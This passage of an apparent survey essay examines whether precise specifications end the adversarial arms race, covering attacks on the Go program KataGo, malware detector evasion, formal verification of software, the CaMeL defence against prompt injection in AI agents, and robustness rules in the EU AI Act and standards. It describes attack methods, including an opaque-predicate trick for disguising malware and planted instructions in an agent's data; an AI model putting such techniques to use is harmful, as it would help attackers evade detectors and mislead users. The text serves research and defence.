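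The instruction had some benefit for weaker models. When the attacker's limit was 16/255, repeating it raised the number of steps for the lightly trained model from 19 to 27, though with a wide margin of error. McDonald and colleagues infer that a security instruction works when the altered image is close enough to what the model saw in training. Similarly, a model with 20 billion parameters gained little from thousands of extra tokens of reasoning per image until the researchers had adversarially trained the part that processes images. Most of their other tests used smaller models, and they have not tried the method on the largest commercial ones.

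## Whether a clear specification ends the arms race

McDonald and colleagues' results suggest that a clear instruction helps a model little if the model is not already robust. Tasks with undisputed goals offer a broader test of whether the arms race comes from the lack of a policy or from the difficulty of learning robust models.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board. They capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A computer can score any finished game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, which they expected to be unusually hard to exploit. Their attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. They trained it as follows:

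1. Start with a network that knows nothing about Go.
2. Let it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
3. When it plans ahead, predict KataGo's replies by running KataGo's own network. (The attacker could run this network on any position but could not see its weights.)
4. Once it wins often enough, switch to a stronger version of KataGo or let KataGo search further ahead.

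The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. These wins depended on those rules, because human players would normally have removed the attacker's stranded stones before counting. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained a second attacker.

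This attacker lures KataGo into forming a closed ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead. It also won 95.7% of games when KataGo made 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how many positions it examines. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker won 72% of games against the unpatched KataGo even when KataGo made ten million visits.

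The attacker nevertheless loses to amateur Go players. Human experts learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

### Three defences and the attacks that followed

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a May 2023 version of KataGo, even without looking ahead, beat the original ring attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games. But that attacker could not adapt. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo and against two defences of their own.

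One defence was nine rounds of adversarial training. Each round trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The other defence used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. Some people suspected that relying on small patches prevented KataGo from recognising large rings.

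| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
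| After nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves it forbids. The other attacks all use rings, which differ in size, position and the stones inside them. People hardly notice these differences and find every version about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn each one separately.

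The defences did make attacks require more computing power. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the defended program's computing power to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but it almost always lost at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that training against any fixed attack takes little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. They suggest that a faster way of finding varied attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. They also suggest training methods that look for unexploitable strategies, or a program that keeps learning while attackers study it.

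Attackers beat a Go program in much the same way as they beat image classifiers, although the goal is clear in Go and often unclear in image classification. Go should also have been easier to defend, because the program is far better than people, its opponent has few legal moves, and playing well against ordinary opponents does not conflict with playing well against attackers. The attackers' success is strong evidence that a missing specification is not the only cause of the arms race.

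A learned decoder for quantum computers, which uses measurements to work out which errors have occurred, gave a similar result on a smaller scale. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an attacking agent found that altering one particular measurement was especially effective at fooling the decoder. Adversarial training cut successful attacks on that measurement by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new agent then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes. The evidence is weaker than in Go, because the altered measurements might sometimes really point to a different error.

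### Recognising a win and guaranteeing one

Because Go has an exact goal, nobody can dispute that KataGo lost a game, whereas the designers of the image defence Sabre and its critic disagreed about what the defence was supposed to withstand. But the rules of Go only determine who has won. They do not provide a method for winning or a practical way to check whether a single move is good.

Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so a program can work backwards from every finished game to find moves that never lead to a forced loss. Nobody can beat this program, because its search has already covered every reply. The rules of Go are just as exact, but the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to compute perfect play. Wang and colleagues could therefore say in advance that KataGo must have weaknesses.

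With perfect play out of reach, Tseng and colleagues had to decide what a robust Go program would be. They use three definitions:

- It never makes a game-losing blunder that a person would avoid.
- Training an attacker to beat it takes a lot of computing power.
- It can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by thinking for longer.

The first refers to human judgement, and the other two concern the resources an attack requires, not whether one exists. Although the rules for winning are complete, defining the property a security engineer would want took further work, and no one is close to proving that it holds.

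Learned players can be fragile in much smaller games too. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) attacked programs that had learned simple kinds of poker and other games by playing against themselves. Further training did not help the programs recover. But this attacker could remove some of a program's moves, which an ordinary opponent cannot do, so the result is weaker evidence about normal play than the Go experiments are.

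Cryptography, Papernot's main example of a field with clear policies, has also had arms races over exactly defined goals. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and nobody should be able to find two files with the same fingerprint. Researchers found such pairs for the widely used functions MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017. The exact definition let anyone quickly confirm these failures, but it did not prevent them. A guarantee still requires a policy, as Papernot claims, because nobody can prove a property without stating it. But it also requires a mechanism that provably meets the policy.

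### Malware that must still work

Malware detection has an exact limit on the attacker that does not involve a norm. The attacker may change a malicious program in any way, as long as the program still does its harm. Unlike a norm ball, this limit ensures that the correct label stays the same, because a program that still does its harm is still malicious.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) states this limit formally. It separates the program itself, which belongs to the "problem space", from the list of numbers that a detector computes from it, which belongs to the "feature space". An attacker can easily calculate which numbers would fool the detector, but there may be no working program that produces them. The paper places four kinds of constraint on a realistic attack:

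- **Transformations:** which changes the attacker is able to make to the program.
- **Semantics:** which behaviour has to stay the same.
- **Preprocessing:** which changes survive if the defender first cleans up the file, for example by removing unused code.
- **Plausibility:** how genuine the result has to look to someone who inspects it.

The paper then proves exactly when an attack exists and uses the same framework to build a new attack on Android malware detectors, so the clearer problem statement helped attackers at least as much as defenders.

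The defender's goal is now easy to write down: give the same answer to any two programs that behave the same way. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always determine whether a program will eventually stop, and it follows that none can always determine whether two programs behave alike. The attacker does not have to solve this general problem. One safe change is enough, such as adding this line to a malicious app:

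if x² + x is odd, run a block of code copied from a popular game

For any whole number x, x² + x equals x(x + 1). One of two consecutive numbers is always even, so the product is even and the copied code never runs. The app behaves as before, but it may now resemble a game to a detector that counts pieces of code. If the defender builds this fact into the detector, the attacker can switch to one that is harder to prove.

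A narrower rule can be provably enforced. If a detector adds points for suspicious features and never subtracts any, adding code to a program cannot lower its score, so no insertion can change the answer from "malicious" to "harmless". This is one way to satisfy the rule proposed earlier for PDF files. However, the detector ignores all evidence that a program is harmless, which probably makes it less accurate. An attacker can also still rewrite or hide the suspicious features.

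Training against realistic changes helps. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) retrained detectors of Android malware on two kinds of attack. Retraining on modified apps protected a detector against attacks of that kind, but retraining on altered lists of numbers did not protect it against real modified apps. As in Go, a detector can learn to resist the attacks that its designers collect, but they have no guarantee that they have collected enough.

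### Proofs about ordinary software

Memory safety is as exactly defined as winning at Go, and people can often prove that a program is memory-safe. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic carried out the project with Theorem, a verification startup.

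The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Like attacks on classifiers, they can find errors but not rule them out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describe how Claude turned such tests into proofs:

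1. Take a fuzz test, compiled together with its library into machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design.
2. Restate the test as a formal property: for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code).
3. Have Claude write a proof that the machine code has this property.
4. Check the proof with Rocq, a program that accepts it only if every step is valid.

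The proofs cover 239 tests and, according to OpenNET, are about 180 million lines long. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

A proof can cover every input by using the reason the code works. Suppose a program copies n bytes into a space that holds 100, but stops with an error if n is greater than 100. Otherwise it copies bytes 0 through n − 1. Since n is at most 100, the last position is at most 99, and every byte fits. This short argument holds for every input because a programmer added the check for this purpose. Nobody chose a neural network's weights for comparable reasons, so a verifier has no such short argument to follow.

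Software repairs can also last. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading structured text files, that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. After such a repair, a proof can show that no input within the limit triggers the fault. By contrast, after KataGo's developer trained it to resist one ring attack, a slightly different ring worked.

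The guarantee covers only the parts of a library that the tests reach, and it assumes a program that runs as a single thread under a simplified model of Linux. The model excludes hardware faults and errors caused by threads interfering with one another. Other teams are extending the method to more common machines. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor type in many PCs and servers.

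A program can also satisfy the no-crash property and still give wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about such bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect them because they seldom cause a crash or any other failure the tools look for. Where a written standard exists, a proof can go beyond crashes and show that a program meets the standard. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the format's published specification.

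As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in the statement being proved matter more. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells verification, give an example in *The proof is in the spec*. Researchers asked an AI system to translate a false piece of reasoning, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", into formal language. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The system's translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an assumption that can never be true, so the false claim became provable and a proof checker would accept the proof.

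Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to say which properties of a piece of software they have verified, instead of calling it "formally verified". Keles expects this to work well for components like databases and badly for user interfaces, and compares the first to a car's engine and the second to its seats. People can describe some features of a good seat, but there is no formula for one. It seems similarly hard to write a formula for recognising a pedestrian or a harmful answer.

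### Enforcing rules outside a language model

If nobody can prove much about a language model, designers can move the rule into ordinary software around it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this to protect AI agents from prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to email the budget to Bob, whose address is in the meeting notes, and an attacker has replaced the address in the notes. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the parts of CaMeL, which would handle this request as follows:

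1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program: find Bob's address in the notes, fetch the budget, and send the budget to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and makes every call to a tool such as email.
3. To find the address, the interpreter passes the notes to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and cannot give the planner instructions. If the notes also contain an order to forward every file, the model may believe it but has no means of carrying it out.
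4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address came from the notes, and only the user and Bob may read the budget.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy function examines the tool, the values and their labels, and either allows or denies the call.

For email, the policy might be

allow send(document, recipient) only if recipient ∈ Readers(document)

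The attacker's address is not on the list of those allowed to read the budget, so the interpreter blocks the email. Separating the two models alone would not have stopped it, because the plan was correct and only the address was false.

This protection does not depend on either model resisting the attack. The budget stays private even if the attack completely fools the quarantined model. People could still make Guo and colleagues' trained model break its exact ranking of instructions. Both approaches start from a precise rule, but CaMeL enforces its rule with code that people can analyse.

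The design is supported by results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent uses for everyday tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and reports that CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences, such as marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it.

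The design makes the agent somewhat less useful. If Bob has a new address that is missing from the budget's list of permitted readers, the policy blocks a legitimate email. If a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's message, the planner can't write a complete plan because it doesn't have access to the message. Letting the message determine the plan would bring back the vulnerability that CaMeL removes.

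The interpreter still has to be sound. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to give strong guarantees about the flow of information. Errors can leak information, for example. Suppose a plan stops with an error only when a secret number is above 50. Anyone who can see whether the plan finished learns something about the number, even though no tool sent it. The paper recommends a language whose compiler can rule out such leaks. *CaMeLoT* adds rules in temporal logic, which describes the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs.

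Another gap appears when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes injections that start as text an attacker has stored in a database and then pass from one agent to the next. If one agent's answer becomes another agent's request, the second agent's planner may treat the attacker's words as a trusted instruction.

CaMeL also cannot check whether a permitted answer is true. If the user asks for a summary of meeting notes, an attacker who has edited them can make the quarantined model write a false summary, and showing it to the user breaks no rule about who may read what. Designers can enforce a policy outside the model only when the harm is an action, such as sending a file to the wrong person. When the harm is a wrong answer, as with a stop sign labelled as a yield sign, the software around the model would need the right answer to block the wrong one.

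## How research and regulation proceed without a specification

Researchers have to measure progress and regulators have to write rules even though nobody has defined the right answer for every input. Most researchers measure robustness within a norm ball, the set of inputs within a fixed distance of a given input. The European Union's AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness but doesn't specify what that level is.

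### A toy problem that attracted the field

In the 2018 lecture that described the norm ball as a toy game, Goodfellow also called it the drosophila of the field. Geneticists study drosophila, a fruit fly, because it is easy to breed and many of their findings apply to other animals. Goodfellow hoped that findings about norm balls would also apply more widely. Each ball extends a known label to unlabelled images, so Goodfellow wanted ε to be as large as possible without changing the class. Goodfellow considers it a misconception that the changes were meant to be invisible.

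This aim also explains the choice of norm. In one of Goodfellow's examples, random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel on an MNIST digit measures 4.8 in the ℓ2 norm, while the closest 4 and 9 in the comparison are 2.83 apart. An ℓ2 ball large enough to include the noise could reach a digit of another class. In the ℓ∞ norm, the noise measures 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart.

Goodfellow had hoped that a simple method would solve the problem both inside and outside the balls, perhaps a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its weights. Instead, the best defences, with or without proofs, were trained directly on the measure.

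Goodfellow then recommended indirect methods, which might improve the robustness score without training on it. The best candidates discouraged a network from giving extreme outputs. Later in 2018, Mosbach and colleagues showed that several of these methods seemed robust mostly because they misled gradient-based attacks. The leading direct method in Goodfellow's lecture was adversarial logit pairing. Within weeks of the lecture, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye had reduced its accuracy under attack to 0.6%.

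One indirect method has since improved randomised smoothing, which needs a classifier that copes with noisy images. In 2022 Carlini and others put an existing diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, in front of an existing classifier. Neither had been trained for robustness, but together they certified 71% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues in 2019. Carlini compared this one model with six years of research on robust networks in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, a talk he gave just before the result came out. The guarantee still covers only perturbations within a norm ball.

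A measure attracts a lot of work when a program can compute it and every new paper has a number to beat. Carlini (2018) linked to a list of all papers on adversarial examples, which had more than 1,000 entries by late 2019. It had 13,697 when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A Waseda research group has continued the list and had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, or about eight a day. Many of these papers concern jailbreaks or poisoned training data, so the figures show the growth of the whole field rather than only work on norm balls. The new entries are all the papers that a classifier trained on Carlini's list scores at 40% or higher, so here too the training data serve as the specification.

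Gilmer and colleagues called the dominance of a single measure "disquieting", because later work had refuted the scores of 18 defences. The measure had also spread to tasks it does not fit, such as malware detection. At least two papers defended malware detectors against attackers who could alter only a few of the features the detector uses. But a malware author has no reason to start from a randomly chosen malicious program, or to alter only a few features.

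They also connect adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. A filter's spam score is informative until spammers write their messages to lower it. The law seems to apply to the norm-ball benchmark too. Robustness in a norm ball would have been good evidence of broader robustness if it had come from a general improvement, but it is weaker evidence when the network was trained for exactly that test. It is still some evidence, since training on norm balls brought Gaziv and colleagues' network closer to human perception.

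### Three aims that need different tests

Carlini's talk distinguishes three things that researchers might want to improve. Each calls for a different test:

| Aim | Suitable test | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robustness | Unusual but genuine inputs, with no attacker | High average accuracy |
| Robustness against the worst-case attack | Adaptive attacks or proofs, over an exactly defined set of changes | No error anywhere in the set, for most inputs |
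| Robustness against practical attacks | Attacks on the whole product, including its query limits and staff | Attacks cost more than they gain |

One test of general-purpose robustness is a photograph Goodfellow took of an apple in a mesh bag. A leading vision model tagged it only as "material". Goodfellow's family weren't sure what it was, but their top guess was an apple. People can label a collection of such pictures once and reuse it to test every model, and a larger collection gives a more precise result. The test doesn't involve searching for errors, so a weak search cannot inflate a model's score.

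A worst-case test requires an exact set of permitted changes, but that set doesn't have to match what any real attacker would do. Carlini asks on one of his slides, "Who even is the adversary here?"

A product can be secure against practical attacks even if its classifier is not robust. An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier often has to submit many slightly different versions of one image. A 2019 defence described in Carlini's talk keeps a record of earlier submissions and blocks people who do this. The classifier still makes the same errors, so its worst-case robustness does not improve, but the defence could make those errors too hard to find. Carlini added, "I don't believe this defense actually works." Other researchers later got past defences of this kind by adapting their queries.

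Testing such a product also requires a different measure of an attacker's effort. Researchers usually count queries, but a 2024 paper in Carlini's *List of Publications* argues that this is misleading for systems that filter out harmful material, because flagged queries can get an account suspended. If a site closes an account after ten flagged uploads, an attack that makes 1,000 queries and has 500 flagged uses up 50 accounts. An attack that makes 5,000 queries and has 50 flagged uses up only five. The second attack is probably much easier in practice, even though it makes five times as many queries.

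Carlini thought in 2022 that "we still have a chance" against practical attacks, and asked for more attacks and defences on practical systems.

### Better tests and a contest without limits

The talk also compares the field with cryptography, which took less than six years to arrive at AES, a cipher Carlini calls "basically perfect". Nobody has proved that AES is secure. People trust it because capable attackers have failed to break it, the same kind of evidence that supports adversarial training. But AES was one of only 15 candidates, which experts around the world spent a few years attacking after NIST, the US standards institute, asked for designs in 1997. Machine learning has had far too many defences for anyone to examine them all so thoroughly.

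In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines to improve the attacks used to evaluate defences. The group included both attackers and defenders, among them Papernot, whose defensive distillation Carlini had broken, and Mądry, whose adversarial training had survived. They observe that most papers proposing defences soon turn out to be wrong. Under the guidelines, designers should state an exact threat model, attack their own defence with full knowledge of it, and release their code. These are rules for testing, and designers who follow them in good faith can still miss a better attack. In 2020, researchers broke thirteen defences whose designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

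A team that included Carlini and Goodfellow tried to change the goal as well. In 2018 they proposed a contest with no limit on the perturbation:

1. A defender submits a classifier that tells birds from bicycles and may decline to answer. It has to answer for at least 80% of a set of ordinary photographs, so it can't succeed by always declining.
2. An attacker submits any image at all.
3. People look at the image and decide whether it clearly shows a bird or a bicycle. Ambiguous images don't count.
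4. If the classifier confidently gives the wrong answer for a clear image, the attacker wins.

The rule that a classifier must never confidently call an obvious bird a bicycle is a good partial specification. Any correct classifier obeys it, and obeying it rules out a real fault. Nobody has to define a bird, because people judge only the images that attackers submit. But since nobody can list every clear image of a bird, people can agree that a classifier has broken the rule and still be unable to prove that another one obeys it.

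The organisers began with a warm-up round of fixed attacks, such as rotating and shifting the photographs, and planned to open the main contest once defences could reliably withstand them. The main contest does not seem to have taken place. Unlike a norm-ball benchmark, it would have needed people to judge each new attack.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act covers systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as some that identify people, screen job applicants or act as safety parts of products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Their security must include, "where appropriate", measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

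The Act's definition resembles Goodfellow's and does not mention the size of the change, so it covers a disguise or a knocked-over sign as well as an invisible perturbation. It fits real attackers much better than a norm ball does. But whether an input causes a "mistake" depends on what the right answer is, which the Act does not define either.

A developer would have trouble telling whether a system complied with Article 15. Suppose two of the CIFAR-10 networks were used for a high-risk job. One has a proven robust accuracy of 35.49% but gets only 57.19% of ordinary photographs right. The other has 73.71% accuracy under the attacks tried so far, but no proof. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of both accuracy and robustness, but it does not say how to trade one against the other, or whether a proof counts for more than withstanding the attacks tried so far. It also requires providers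 to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but has no such rule for robustness.

Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those of machine learning research. Article 15 covers errors and faults in one paragraph and deliberate attacks in another, under cybersecurity, whereas machine learning researchers often use "robustness" for both.

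There is a good argument for the Act's vague wording. Laws often require "reasonable care" and leave courts to decide what that means. If the Act had required robustness to pixel changes of up to 8/255, it would have made a toy problem compulsory, and providers would have trained for it. But someone still has to supply the details. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. The Act also relies on harmonised standards, which are technical documents written by European standards bodies. A system that conforms to one of these standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

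These standards are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives this as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, including Article 15. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of products already under EU safety law. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly.

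Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286, received official recognition in October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, and not how robust a classifier has to be. A draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems went out for public comment in March 2026, according to *Нацрти стандарта на јавној расправи од марта 2026. године* (2026), a list from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make the drafting process more open.

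Without a required level of robustness, a checklist can only record whether someone has done the work. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, contains yes-or-no items of this kind. One item is whether the provider has completed and recorded reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. A developer can easily tell whether such a report exists, but a report showing that every attack succeeded would also earn a "yes".

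### What NIST and ISO offer

NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and of ways to mitigate them, in March 2025. Developers do not have to follow this voluntary guidance, but they can use it to check which attacks they have overlooked. It identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the defences against evasion that have proved most resilient, and notes that they reduce accuracy or require more computing power. It also notes that mitigations have theoretical limits, and that organisations may need to manage the remaining risk by means other than testing against attacks.

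ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the AI Act. It describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The user states a property and the range of inputs over which it should hold, and a tool tries to prove it. One such property is stability, where the output stays the same, or nearly so, throughout the range. A successful proof establishes that the network has the property over that range, but someone still has to choose the range and decide how many inputs need a proof. A developer who chose a tiny perturbation bound ε could prove stability for almost every input without making the product noticeably safer.

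A European standard could combine the two by fixing a range and a threshold for one use, such as reading a certain kind of medical scan. Whoever writes it would have to decide which changes to a scan leave the correct diagnosis the same. That decision would amount to the missing security policy for one narrow task, on which experts may be able to agree.

### Narrow benchmarks or deployed systems

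Goodfellow valued norm balls for their clarity and difficulty, and the clarity has helped when people disagreed. Because everyone agreed on which changes counted, Zhang and colleagues could show that a defence with a reported robust accuracy of about 72% had a true robust accuracy of at most about 11%. The critics of research on language models want more problems defined this exactly, because their field has few.

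Gilmer and colleagues would start from a product that someone has a reason to attack. In 2018 they knew of no applied work that used the standard norm-ball rules to secure a real system and also analysed its likely attackers. In their account of malware detection, companies often deploy a learned detector assuming that a determined attacker can fool it. They use it against known types of malware from unskilled attackers, or to send each sample to the right expert. For the second use, a good test would be how much of the experts' time the detector saves, which a robustness score does not measure.

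Goodfellow also wanted researchers to study "messy real problems" alongside toy ones. If two models make the same number of errors, Goodfellow prefers one whose errors are less useful to an attacker, or one whose answers are partly random, so that an attacker can't keep reusing one successful input. Testers can estimate both properties for a particular product, but someone still has to recognise the errors that attacks find.

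Experiments on deployed commercial products are hard to repeat, and findings about one spam filter may not apply to another. Norm balls therefore seem better for studying why networks fail, but a claim that a product is secure needs evidence about that product.

In biometrics, the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test whether face and fingerprint readers can detect known types of fakes. Testers make fakes of several types, such as printed photographs and masks, and report how often the system accepts each type as genuine. Reporting the types separately prevents a good result on photographs from hiding a bad one on masks. The testers know which samples are fake because they made them. If a buyer or regulator sets a maximum error rate, a developer can tell whether the system meets it for the types tested. The test doesn't measure how well the system detects types of fakes that the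 testers didn't think to make.
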